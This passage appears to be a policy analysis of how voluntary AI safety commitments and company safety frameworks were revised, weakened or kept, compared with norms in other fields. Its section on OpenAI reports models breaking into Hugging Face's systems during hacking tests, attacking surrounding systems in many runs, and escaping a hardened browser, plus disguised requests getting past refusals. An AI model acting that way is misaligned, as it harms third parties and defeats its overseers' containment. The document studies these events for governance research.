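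Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejected the whole approach, arguing that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the risks (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). He is probably right that a pledge cannot remove the reasons for racing, but Congress was not about to remove them either. Duball reports that Trump opposed federal legislation and that Congress was deadlocked. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advances in technology had made obsolete the House's own AI report, which was less than two years old.

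The accord could weaken support for a law, as voluntary programmes did in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments. But the companies have now agreed in writing that legislation might make sense, so they would find it awkward to oppose a bill containing the same four layers.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the signatories agreed to some in a meeting with an administration task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put controls in place by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor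 model safety'* that the auditors still have no deadline for finishing.

The follow-up, a meeting with officials and a calendar, came within ten weeks and is more than the 2023 signatories seem to have had. But it depends entirely on the administration's continuing interest, and the first deadlines have not yet arrived, so no one can judge whether they will be met.

### How much of this was technology?

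Advancing capability clearly ended only one of these restraints, OpenAI's withholding of GPT-2. Once outsiders could train the same model for $50,000, withholding it no longer protected anyone. Even in this case, OpenAI had planned to release the model eventually.

Advances in AI weakened Google's weapons pledge indirectly. Better models made AI more useful to armed forces, so Google gave up more each year by refusing the work. But the pledge's wording had not become outdated, and a company that did not want to build weapons could have refused as clearly in 2025 as in 2018. Customers and rivals had more influence on Google's decision. The Pentagon was offering large contracts, and Google's main competitors had all begun defence work before it changed its rule.

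In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and within a day OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic kept its restriction, so this was not decay, but other companies could see how hard a customer can push and that refusing could lose them federal business.

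Changes of government most affected the pledges made to governments. The Biden administration had said it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities, but its successor had no reason to put effort into a rival's project. The hosts of the summit after Seoul had other priorities. In both cases the text remained, but the people who might have asked about it moved on. This kind of decay attracts little notice and is hard to date. It may also have changed less than it seems, since compliance with the White House commitments was already patchy under Biden.

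Rivalry between AI developers has affected all of these pledges, and the Asilomar principle against racing has probably fared worst. The companies that signed the 2026 accord were competing harder than any laboratory was in 2017.

Advances in capability also revived political interest in AI safety. An administration that began by revoking safety requirements was asking for audits 20 months later, because models had started breaking into other people's computers. The 2023 text already included testing for cyber abilities, so the incidents did not make the older pledges obsolete. Russia's missile test had a similar effect when it led to the American pledge on satellites. If this is how these norms get renewed, they will tend to be renewed after something has gone wrong.

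### The dates on the four measures

Ages are as of early December 2026.

| Norm | First revision | Time to bite | First known breach | Weakening or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles, from January 2017 | None known | 0 for the principle against racing | No clear date; a public complaint after about 74 months | None formally |
| Google's weapons pledge, from 7 June 2018 | Just under 80 months | 0 | None undisputed | Just under 80 months |
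| Withholding of GPT-2, from 14 February 2019 | About 3 months | 0 | None | Just under 9 months, when OpenAI released the full model |
| White House commitments, from 21 July 2023 | About 2 months, when new signatories got a different scope | Less than 8 months | No clear date | None formally after 40 months |
| Seoul commitments, from 21 May 2024 | None known | Just under 9 months for the duty to publish | Just under 9 months, when several companies missed the deadline | None formally after 30 months |
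| Joint Commitment, from 29 September 2026 | 2 months, when the signatories added dates | 0 | None known | None |

The last column is the least informative here because nobody has formally withdrawn from any of the pledges made to governments. These pledges carry no penalty and little monitoring, so a signatory that has lost interest gains nothing by announcing it. Google, by contrast, had to delete its weapons pledge in public because employees and reporters would have held the company to it.

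## Company safety frameworks: what happened when the thresholds came near

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish policies on severe risk, usually called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic had already published the first in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months.

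A framework consists mostly of if-then promises. The company names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has the capability, the company must put the stated safeguards in place before going further. Progress should therefore trigger the rule, whereas it made the 200-letter standard for DNA screening outdated.

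Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of 2023. ASL-3, for more dangerous models, called for stronger defences against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what such models would be like.

### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
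|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First text |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | More time between tests, looser rules on how to test, a new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Two AI research thresholds instead of one; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Fewer kinds of thief that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
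| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power over outside reviews for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | New wording for the AI research threshold |

Anthropic (2026) explains most of these changes on its website and links to marked-up comparisons for several versions, but not for 3.0. Stelling and colleagues had complained that companies seldom publish this kind of change log. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026.

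Under version 1.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, tests were meant to establish that a model would stay below the next threshold even if its effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better algorithms) grew sixfold. Version 3.4 (2026) uses ninefold growth a year to illustrate normal progress. At that pace, a sixfold buffer lasts just under ten months. If progress ran twice as fast, which Anthropic defines as 81-fold growth a year, the buffer would last less than five months.

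In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had not fully followed its own rules. It finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one domain did not design its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. These lapses were small, and outsiders know about them because Anthropic looked for and published them.

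Anthropic then relaxed the rules. Version 2.0 allowed six months between tests and dropped the sixfold figure because, Anthropic said, nobody could yet predict a buffer so precisely. It also said the shorter deadline had made its teams rush, which is believable. But a company that extends a deadline straight after missing it can't easily prove that it was acting on what it had learned and not just making the rules easier to meet.

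Version 2.2 raises the same suspicion. It exempted Anthropic from defending its models against sophisticated insiders, eight days before the company first activated ASL-3. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that people seeking a weapon were more likely to trick the model into helping them than to steal it.

### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in its last version before 3.0, publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, which implied a pause if the safeguards were late. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said its biggest change was the move away from implied promises to pause.

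| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Do not train or deploy | Delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Anthropic would provide it at a higher level | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Next AI research threshold | AI can do the job of an entry-level researcher | AI can double the pace of AI progress |
| Duty at that threshold | Publish a case that the risks are acceptable | Pursue a list of company safety goals |

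On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Only two weeks later, it removed the AI research threshold that had required this judgment. However, Anthropic had promised to report on the sabotage risk of any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold, and it published the first such report on the day of the Opus 4.6 determination.

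Version 3.0 kept the ASL-3 protections already in use, the officer responsible for the policy, anonymous reporting by staff, and a roughly annual outside check on whether Anthropic follows its procedures. Williams and Freund conclude that the company weakened its promises about future safeguards but did not lower any existing ones.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) added two kinds of document. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, covers every publicly released model and the riskiest models used internally, and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the dangers. An outside expert must review the report if it covers a model above the AI research threshold and Anthropic has removed information that a safety researcher would need. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals that Anthropic calls "not hard commitments".

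### Escape clauses old and new

The promise to pause had always been conditional. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) broadened the exception, according to Williams and Freund. A footnote let the company lower its safeguards if any rival was passing one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures, though the company would also press the US government to act.

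Under the old text, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not match them. Version 3.0 has the company start with weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has built or is about to build a model above the AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Neither situation covers a close race between developers of varying caution, which is roughly the race that exists now and the one where the pressure to cut corners would be greatest.

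### The three reasons for the change

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act as well. It gave three reasons why this had not worked and why it was restructuring its policy: its tests had not produced clear results, politics had turned against regulation, and no company could build the strongest safeguards alone (Anthropic, 2026).

In biology, testing has not settled how much risk the models pose. Claude models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But a model that answers questions about viruses may still be little use to a novice in a laboratory. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out whether the models help in practice, and the results were also ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they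 finish.

This explains why a crossed threshold failed to convince governments, but it is a much weaker reason to drop a pause, because a company can decide in advance to act as if a threshold has been crossed when it is unsure. Anthropic did this with ASL-3, putting the safeguards into use without proof that they were needed.

The political reason soon became outdated. In February 2026 Anthropic complained that Washington was putting competitiveness first and that safety had gained no real support there. Seven months later the president signed an accord with six AI companies on outside audits. The accord is voluntary, though, so Anthropic was right not to count on a law.

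The third reason is the strongest. RAND, an American research institute, has described a level of security meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, and considers it "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the higher ASLs loosely enough to meet them, but said this would defeat the ASLs' purpose. It also argued that if one developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

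Anthropic says in the same passage of the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It weakened the rule before it had to choose between pausing and cheating. Technology influenced that decision mainly through Anthropic's expectations of future capabilities.

### What the critics said

Williams and Freund at first viewed the change rather negatively but came to see it more positively. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that a company would break. They also report the argument that a threshold that triggers a costly pause gives a company a reason not to declare that it has crossed one.

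Williams and Freund still have substantial worries. A pause would have been a credible alarm, and a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release will not have the same effect. Anthropic had also let people believe that its old promise was firmer than it was, so some now trust the new ones less. Many companies had copied its framework, and they might now copy the retreat without the new reports. Williams and Freund suggest commitments that Anthropic could easily have added, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals.

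They also argue that if the problem is that no company can act alone, as Anthropic says, then it should be campaigning harder for regulation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, made a related complaint in October in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He thought a leaked draft bill from the company was not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden. He credits Anthropic with bold and costly stands but considers its safety culture inadequate. He thinks the company looks good to people who expect care and competence to solve the problem, but insufficient to those who think the problem is harder than that.

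### Did AI double the pace of AI research?

Less than nine months after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic decided that it had met the new AI research threshold. Under version 3.4, a company-wide doubling counts if Anthropic observes or *expects* as much progress in one year as it would otherwise see in two, and if automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase. (A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost would also count.)

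The evidence was extremely close to the threshold. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

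On 6 November, the day after METR published, Ajeya Cotra interpreted the same evidence as showing that the threshold had been crossed, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but had not worked on the project or seen the private report. So colleagues with a precise definition and a good deal of data still disagreed. No test score would have settled the disagreement, because it was partly about how much progress there would have been without AI.

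*Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article (Zinner, 2026), compares three versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and on 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 9 November, it published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it said in the prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

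Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company can face legal penalties for misleading investors in a prospectus, so securities law may have done more than the voluntary policy to get this fact disclosed.

Counting expectations is sensible because evidence of faster progress arrives after the research that caused it, and a company that waits for proof will apply its safeguards late. But counting expectations also makes the decision very hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers.

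Under the policy, crossing this threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, thorough records of its AI development, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour and an outside review, but does not require the company to stop anything. In the November filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

### OpenAI and the Astra model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has changed less often. The first version, from December 2023, had four levels of risk, from low to critical, and scored each model before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its score after safeguards was medium or lower, and had to stop developing it if that score was critical.

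The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards. Release became easier, because OpenAI now only has to judge the safeguards sufficient, whereas in 2023 they had to bring a critical model down two levels, to medium. The 2025 version also added a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.

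In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one that OpenAI has since deactivated, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI paused the research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then restored them one by one.

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a different model, Astra, which was still in development. It said so publicly the next day. A model reaches the Critical threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company was pausing any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter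 security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI also wrote that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

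That sentence is an unusually clear admission that the technology had outgrown a norm. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and the framework focused on what a High model might do after release, but the harm happened during testing. OpenAI had been monitoring the training runs it considered most dangerous, but not every run in which a model could use tools. It now requires monitoring for all such runs with models at least as capable as Sol, and estimates that this adds about 20% to the computation being monitored.

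OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, three weeks after its warning. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) formally rated Astra as Critical and judged the safeguards good enough for release. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI suspected the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 newer flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate exercise, experts watched it break out of a hardened browser.

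The evidence for the safeguards also came from OpenAI's own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, against 59% for Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. These are large improvements, but about one disguised request in twelve still got past Astra. OpenAI relies on other filters to catch those, and at first it limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. It later released the model as GPT-6 Astra, followed by a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

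Some Astra training continued after 7 August, but this did not plainly breach OpenAI's framework, because the training followed the stricter rules and the framework required a halt only until OpenAI had specified safeguards. It is unclear how much of the slowdown came from the framework. OpenAI attributes its slower pace, including the two-week pause, to the combination of the Hugging Face incident, the early evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its own research. The threshold more clearly explains the extra restrictions on Astra itself.

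OpenAI also made every decision in this sequence. Within 26 days, it rated the model, wrote the standard for the safeguards and found that it had met that standard.

### Conditional promises at Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The September version widened the framework's scope by adding a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. But since at least the February version, Google has said that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

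Under its framework of February 2025, Meta would stop developing a model that reached the critical level of risk. A model was critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and Meta could not reduce the risk. If a rival had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta's would not count as critical, and the commitment to stop would not apply.

By February 2026, all four companies had therefore made their strictest promises depend on what their competitors did. If one developer relaxes its promises, the others can use that to justify relaxing theirs without technically breaking a rule. Anthropic's clause about matching rivals with stronger safeguards could instead lead it to strengthen its own, but the clause requires only a "significant effort" and no delay.

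### Restraint with and without a clause

The frameworks changed what companies do. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, 20 months after promising them, and built filters that block dangerous requests about biology and chemistry. It says it developed the filters because of its framework. OpenAI strengthened its biological safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached its High capability threshold, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High for hacking. These duties burdened the companies but did not stop them from selling their best models, which may be why the companies met them.

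The softer goals in version 3.0 have done fairly well too. Anthropic launched its security research projects by April 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company also finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months early. The system had to match or beat the combined findings of the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for such weaknesses. Anthropic chose the goal and assessed the result itself, but the goal was a meaningful one, since the company had only "moderate confidence" of success when it set the target.

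The most surprising evidence came on 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the explanation that Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also suspended general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

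Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a company that delays can lose much of its lead while its rivals keep advancing the field. Anthropic itself makes this argument against pausing alone.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news, and that it was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies. Two points weigh against dismissing the delay as easy publicity: Anthropic could not have known how the market would react, and, as a commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out, it was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

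In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues for slowing down. Anthropic plans to publish a policy on the pace of its research by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

Williams and Freund accepted the loss of the pause clause in version 3.0 partly because they thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause. Anthropic then chose to delay a major training run, which weakens that defence and suggests it might have been able to keep a modest version of the promise. But the delay also supports Anthropic's claim that dropping the clause did not mean giving up restraint.

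A voluntary delay still gives outsiders less assurance than a kept promise. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to delay the next model until stated safeguards were in place. Now it decides whether to wait, for how long, and which safeguards are good enough, and it could decide differently next time without breaking any rule.

### The dates on the four measures

| Measure | Anthropic's policy, from 19 September 2023 | OpenAI's framework, from 18 December 2023 |
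|---|---|---|
| First revision | Just under 13 months | Just under 16 months |
| Time to bite | 20 months, for ASL-3 | About 18 months, as models approached High in biology; just under 32 for Critical |
| First known breach | Less than 13 months, by Anthropic's own account | None undisputed |
| Weakening or withdrawal | Just under 13 months for the testing rules and escape clause; 29 months for the promise to pause | Just under 16 months, when the 2025 text eased the conditions for release |

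Both companies first weakened their frameworks before they reached the first important threshold. Thirty-two months after adopting its framework, OpenAI said that it needed to go beyond it. As of early December 2026, the company had promised a new version but had not said when it would publish one.

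## How long the norms lasted and which design features mattered

Anthropic and OpenAI both weakened their safety frameworks within 16 months of adopting them. Some earlier norms also loosened quickly. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA after 30 months, and Google's Project Zero loosened its disclosure deadline after seven months. The table lists 21 norms in order of adoption. Times are in months from adoption, and "none in 137" means that no such event was known as of early December 2026, 137 months after adoption.

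| Norm | First revision | Time to bite | First known breach | Weakening or withdrawal | What changed or ended it | Design features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | 7 | 0 | None | 7 | Scientists let most work resume | Meeting due the next year |
| NIH Guidelines, 1976 | 30 | 0 | Under 12 | 30 | New knowledge, European competition | Yearly review, standing body, funding link |
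| 14-day embryo limit, 1979 | 504 | About 444 | None | 504 | Laboratories came close to the limit | Five-yearly review and standing body (stem cell society); law or licensing in some countries |
| CERT/CC's 45-day deadline, 2000 | None in 308, to June 2026 | 0 | No clear date | None known | Nothing; the centre negotiates exceptions | Standing body |
| 25-year debris rule, 2002 | Under 59; none for the 25 years | 0 | No clear date | None in 289 | Launches outgrew it | Standing body; stricter US licensing rule from 2024 |
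| Gene synthesis protocol, 2009 | 96 | 0 | None undisputed | None in 204 | Updates for new products and federal rules | Standing body |
| US DNA screening guidance, 2010 | 156 | 0 | No clear date | None clear | Technology outgrew the 200-letter standard | Undated promise of review |
| Project Zero's 90 days, 2014 | 7 | 0 | 6 or less | 7 | Dispute with Microsoft; later, AI | Standing body |
| UN cyber norms, 2015 | None in 137 | 0 | Under 6 | None in 137 | States disregarded them | Standing body from 2026 |
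| US-China cyber accord, 2015 | None known | 0 | About 30 | About 26, in practice | Relations worsened | Twice-yearly ministerial talks |
| Statement on heritable editing, 2015 | 36 | 0 | Under 36 | 36 | Organisers proposed a route to trials | Undated call for regular review |
| Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | None known | 0 | No clear date | None formally | Competition | None |
| Google's weapons pledge, 2018 | Under 80 | 0 | None undisputed | Under 80 | Military demand, rivals' contracts | None |
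| Withholding of GPT-2, 2019 | 3 | 0 | None | Under 9 | Planned release; outsiders copied the model | Review after six months |
| Missile test pledge, 2022 | None in 55 | 0 | None | None in 55 | Nothing so far | None |
| White House AI commitments, 2023 | 2 | Under 8 | No clear date | None formally in 40 | Change of government | Capability trigger |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Under 13 | 20 | Under 13 | Under 13; 29 for the promise to pause | Unclear tests, competition | Capability triggers |
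| OpenAI's framework, 2023 | Under 16 | About 18 | None undisputed | Under 16 | Easier conditions for release | Capability triggers |
| US DNA screening framework, 2024 | 5 | 0 | None | 5 | Narrower final text; a new president reopened it | Funding link |
| Seoul AI commitments, 2024 | None known | Under 9 | Under 9 | None formally in 30 | Later hosts had other priorities | Triggers that each company sets |
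| Joint Commitment on AI, 2026 | 2 | 0 | None | None | Signatories added deadlines | Regular company meetings |

### The ranking depends on the measure

The wording of the UN cyber norms has not changed in 137 months, so they look very durable by time to first revision. They are among the worst by time to first breach, because hackers cut off power in Ukraine within six months. Project Zero's 90-day deadline is still in force after 148 months, and vendors mostly meet it, even though it looks fragile on both of those measures and on time to weakening.

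The 14-day limit does well on every measure. However, the stem cell society kept its outright ban for only five years after laboratories first came close to the limit in 2016.

Revisions usually weakened these norms. Fifteen of the 21 have been revised at least once, and in nine cases the first revision was also the first weakening. Some of those nine revisions had good reasons behind them, as at NIH, but frequent revision is clearly not in itself a sign that a norm is well maintained. An unchanged text doesn't show that a norm is still being followed, either. By the American account, China stopped honouring the 2015 accord while its wording stayed the same.

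### Did AI norms decay faster?

AI norms were revised sooner than the others. Among norms at least two years old, four of the seven on AI were revised within two years, compared with three of the other 13. Technology also reached the thresholds in AI norms sooner. When an AI norm set a threshold above existing models, new models reached it in between about 8 and 20 months, compared with 37 years for the 14-day limit on embryo research.

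But AI norms did not weaken noticeably faster than the others. Three of the seven AI norms old enough to compare had weakened within 30 months of adoption, as had five of the 13 other norms. Excluding the 1974 pause and the withholding of GPT-2, which were always temporary, the figures are two of six and four of 12, a third of each group.

Measuring how long norms last in calendar time also makes those for slowly advancing technologies look more durable than they are. Counting how many times capability doubled while a norm lasted is a fairer test. Anthropic's illustration of normal progress is ninefold annual growth in effective compute, which means a doubling about every 3.8 months.

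| Norm | Period | Growth in that time | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day limit, to the first weakening | 42 years | Embryo survival, from 5–6 days to about 13 | 1.1–1.4 |
| 25-year debris rule, text unchanged | 2002 to 2025 | Satellites launched a year, from about 100 to 4,000 | 5.3 |
| Anthropic's testing rules, to the first weakening | 13 months | Effective compute, about 11-fold | 3.4 |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, to its removal | 29 months | Effective compute, about 200-fold | 7.7 |

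Relative to the pace of the technology, there is no sign that AI norms decayed faster, and Anthropic's promises outlasted the embryo limit. This comparison is rough because computation is an input, and a model trained with ten times as much of it is not ten times as dangerous, whereas the 14-day rule directly limits days of survival. Growth in 2023 may also have differed from Anthropic's 2026 illustration.

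Calendar time still matters for keeping rules up to date, because committees do not work faster when technology advances faster. The stem cell society's working group debated the 14-day limit for 14 months. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, it would increase about 13-fold in that time.

### Review clauses

Reviews with a set date generally took place. The biologists of 1974 held their meeting on schedule and replaced the pause with rules. NIH's annual reviews helped it adjust containment as knowledge improved. OpenAI revisited its GPT-2 decision after six months, as promised, and the stem cell society has kept to its five-year cycle.

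Promises to review "regularly" did worse. The American guidance on DNA screening went 13 years without a revision, and one attempt to review it lapsed. The debris committee can update its guidelines at any time but has never changed the 25-year limit.

A set date forces a decision that people would otherwise put off, but it does not determine which way the decision goes. The stem cell society's five-year cycle, for example, helped weaken the 14-day limit.

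Even in binding regulation, agencies often fail to carry out planned reviews. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) screened 32 American initiatives, mostly in health, safety and the environment, for programmes that both committed in advance to re-examine a rule and made a systematic effort to gather new evidence for the review. Only five qualified. Six of the rejected initiatives were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any of those reviews had taken place.

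The most developed of the five programmes sets limits on air pollution. Congress required a review of the science every five years, but the Environmental Protection Agency fell behind, and several reviews began only after lawsuits. Still, the reviews improved the rules. The agency first measured all airborne particles together, then focused on those under 10 micrometres across and later on those under 2.5, as studies linked smaller particles to worse health. Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews.

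McCray and colleagues found that all five programmes separated the people who assess the evidence from those who change the rule. In aviation, one agency investigates crashes and another certifies aircraft. They also found that the pressure for such programmes came from outside the agencies, often from Congress. Voluntary norms seldom have this separation or outside pressure. An American court can order a regulator to start an overdue review, but nobody could have sued the debris committee for not revising its rule.

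The study also rejected programmes that gathered new evidence but changed nothing, and those that changed their rules without gathering evidence first. Voluntary norms have failed in both ways. The European Space Agency measures space debris every year, but the committee it belongs to has kept the 25-year limit. Google deleted its weapons pledge without presenting new evidence about the harm AI weapons might do.

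A scheduled review also gives people a reason to produce evidence, since they know someone will use it. European biologists, for example, planned their experiments with a mouse virus partly to get the recombinant DNA rules relaxed. Their evidence was useful, but the people most eager to supply evidence will often be those who want a looser rule.

### Agreements that expire

Treaty negotiators often go further than a review clause and give the whole agreement an end date. To explain why, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos modelled states that are unsure how an agreement will divide its benefits but learn from experience (*Loosening the Ties that Bind*, 2001). In her model, the more uncertain states are, the more they gain from a limited term followed by renegotiation. Her main example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members gave it an initial term of 25 years and made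 it permanent in 1995.

Koremenos (2005), *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, then tested a related model on a random sample of agreements about economics, the environment, human rights and security. States used end dates more when they faced greater uncertainty and were more averse to risk, and less when end dates were costly. Koremenos (2009), a working paper titled *The Continent of International Law*, classified the problems behind 145 agreements and found uncertainty about future conditions in 66% of them. Her later book of the same title, Koremenos (2016), reports that over 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones had a limited term.

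The 2001 model also includes "noise", meaning changes in outcomes that have nothing to do with the agreement. The more noise there is, the less the parties can learn from experience and the less they gain from renegotiating. This may help explain why Google could judge a change to its disclosure rule within a year, while governments still argue about the UN cyber norms. Google could count the flaws that vendors fixed in time, whereas the number of cyberattacks depends on wars, politics and many other factors as well as the norms.

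Hardly any of the 21 voluntary norms had an end date, probably because parties can leave a voluntary norm at any time and do not need a planned exit. But an end date would require adherents to say openly whether they still accepted the norm. Nobody has had to do so for the White House commitments since the administration changed.

Koremenos's work explains why states choose flexible terms, but it does not establish that flexible agreements last longer. If negotiators add flexibility where they expect trouble, flexible agreements could fail more often even if flexibility did not cause the failures. The same caution applies to every design feature in the table.

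### Capability-indexed triggers

Only AI norms had triggers tied to capability, so their record has no real parallel in the other fields. In the best cases, the triggers worked as intended, and obligations took effect as capabilities advanced. Anthropic activated stronger safeguards and OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model, both without renegotiating anything first.

The companies kept the duties they could manage, but Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before a pause was required. When a burdensome duty depends on a trigger, the company knows in advance that it may take effect. If the company also sets the threshold and runs the test, it can change the rule before then.

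Triggers can also be tied to the wrong thing or be too hard to measure. OpenAI's framework focused on the period after release, but the harm happened during testing. Anthropic's AI research threshold depended on guesses about how fast research would have gone without AI.

The nearest equivalent elsewhere is the European Space Agency's limit on collision risk, which becomes stricter as an orbit fills up. Outsiders can estimate that risk from tracking data, so the limit is harder to reinterpret than a company's private judgment about its own research.

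### Standing bodies

Whether a standing body kept its norm current depended largely on how many parties had to agree. At NIH, the director decided on a committee's advice, and the agency relaxed its rules four times between December 1978 and July 1981. Google alone decides Project Zero's policy and had revised it four times by 2025. The debris committee needs the consent of 13 space agencies and took more than 17 years to make its first substantive change. The UN's cyber forum also decides by consensus.

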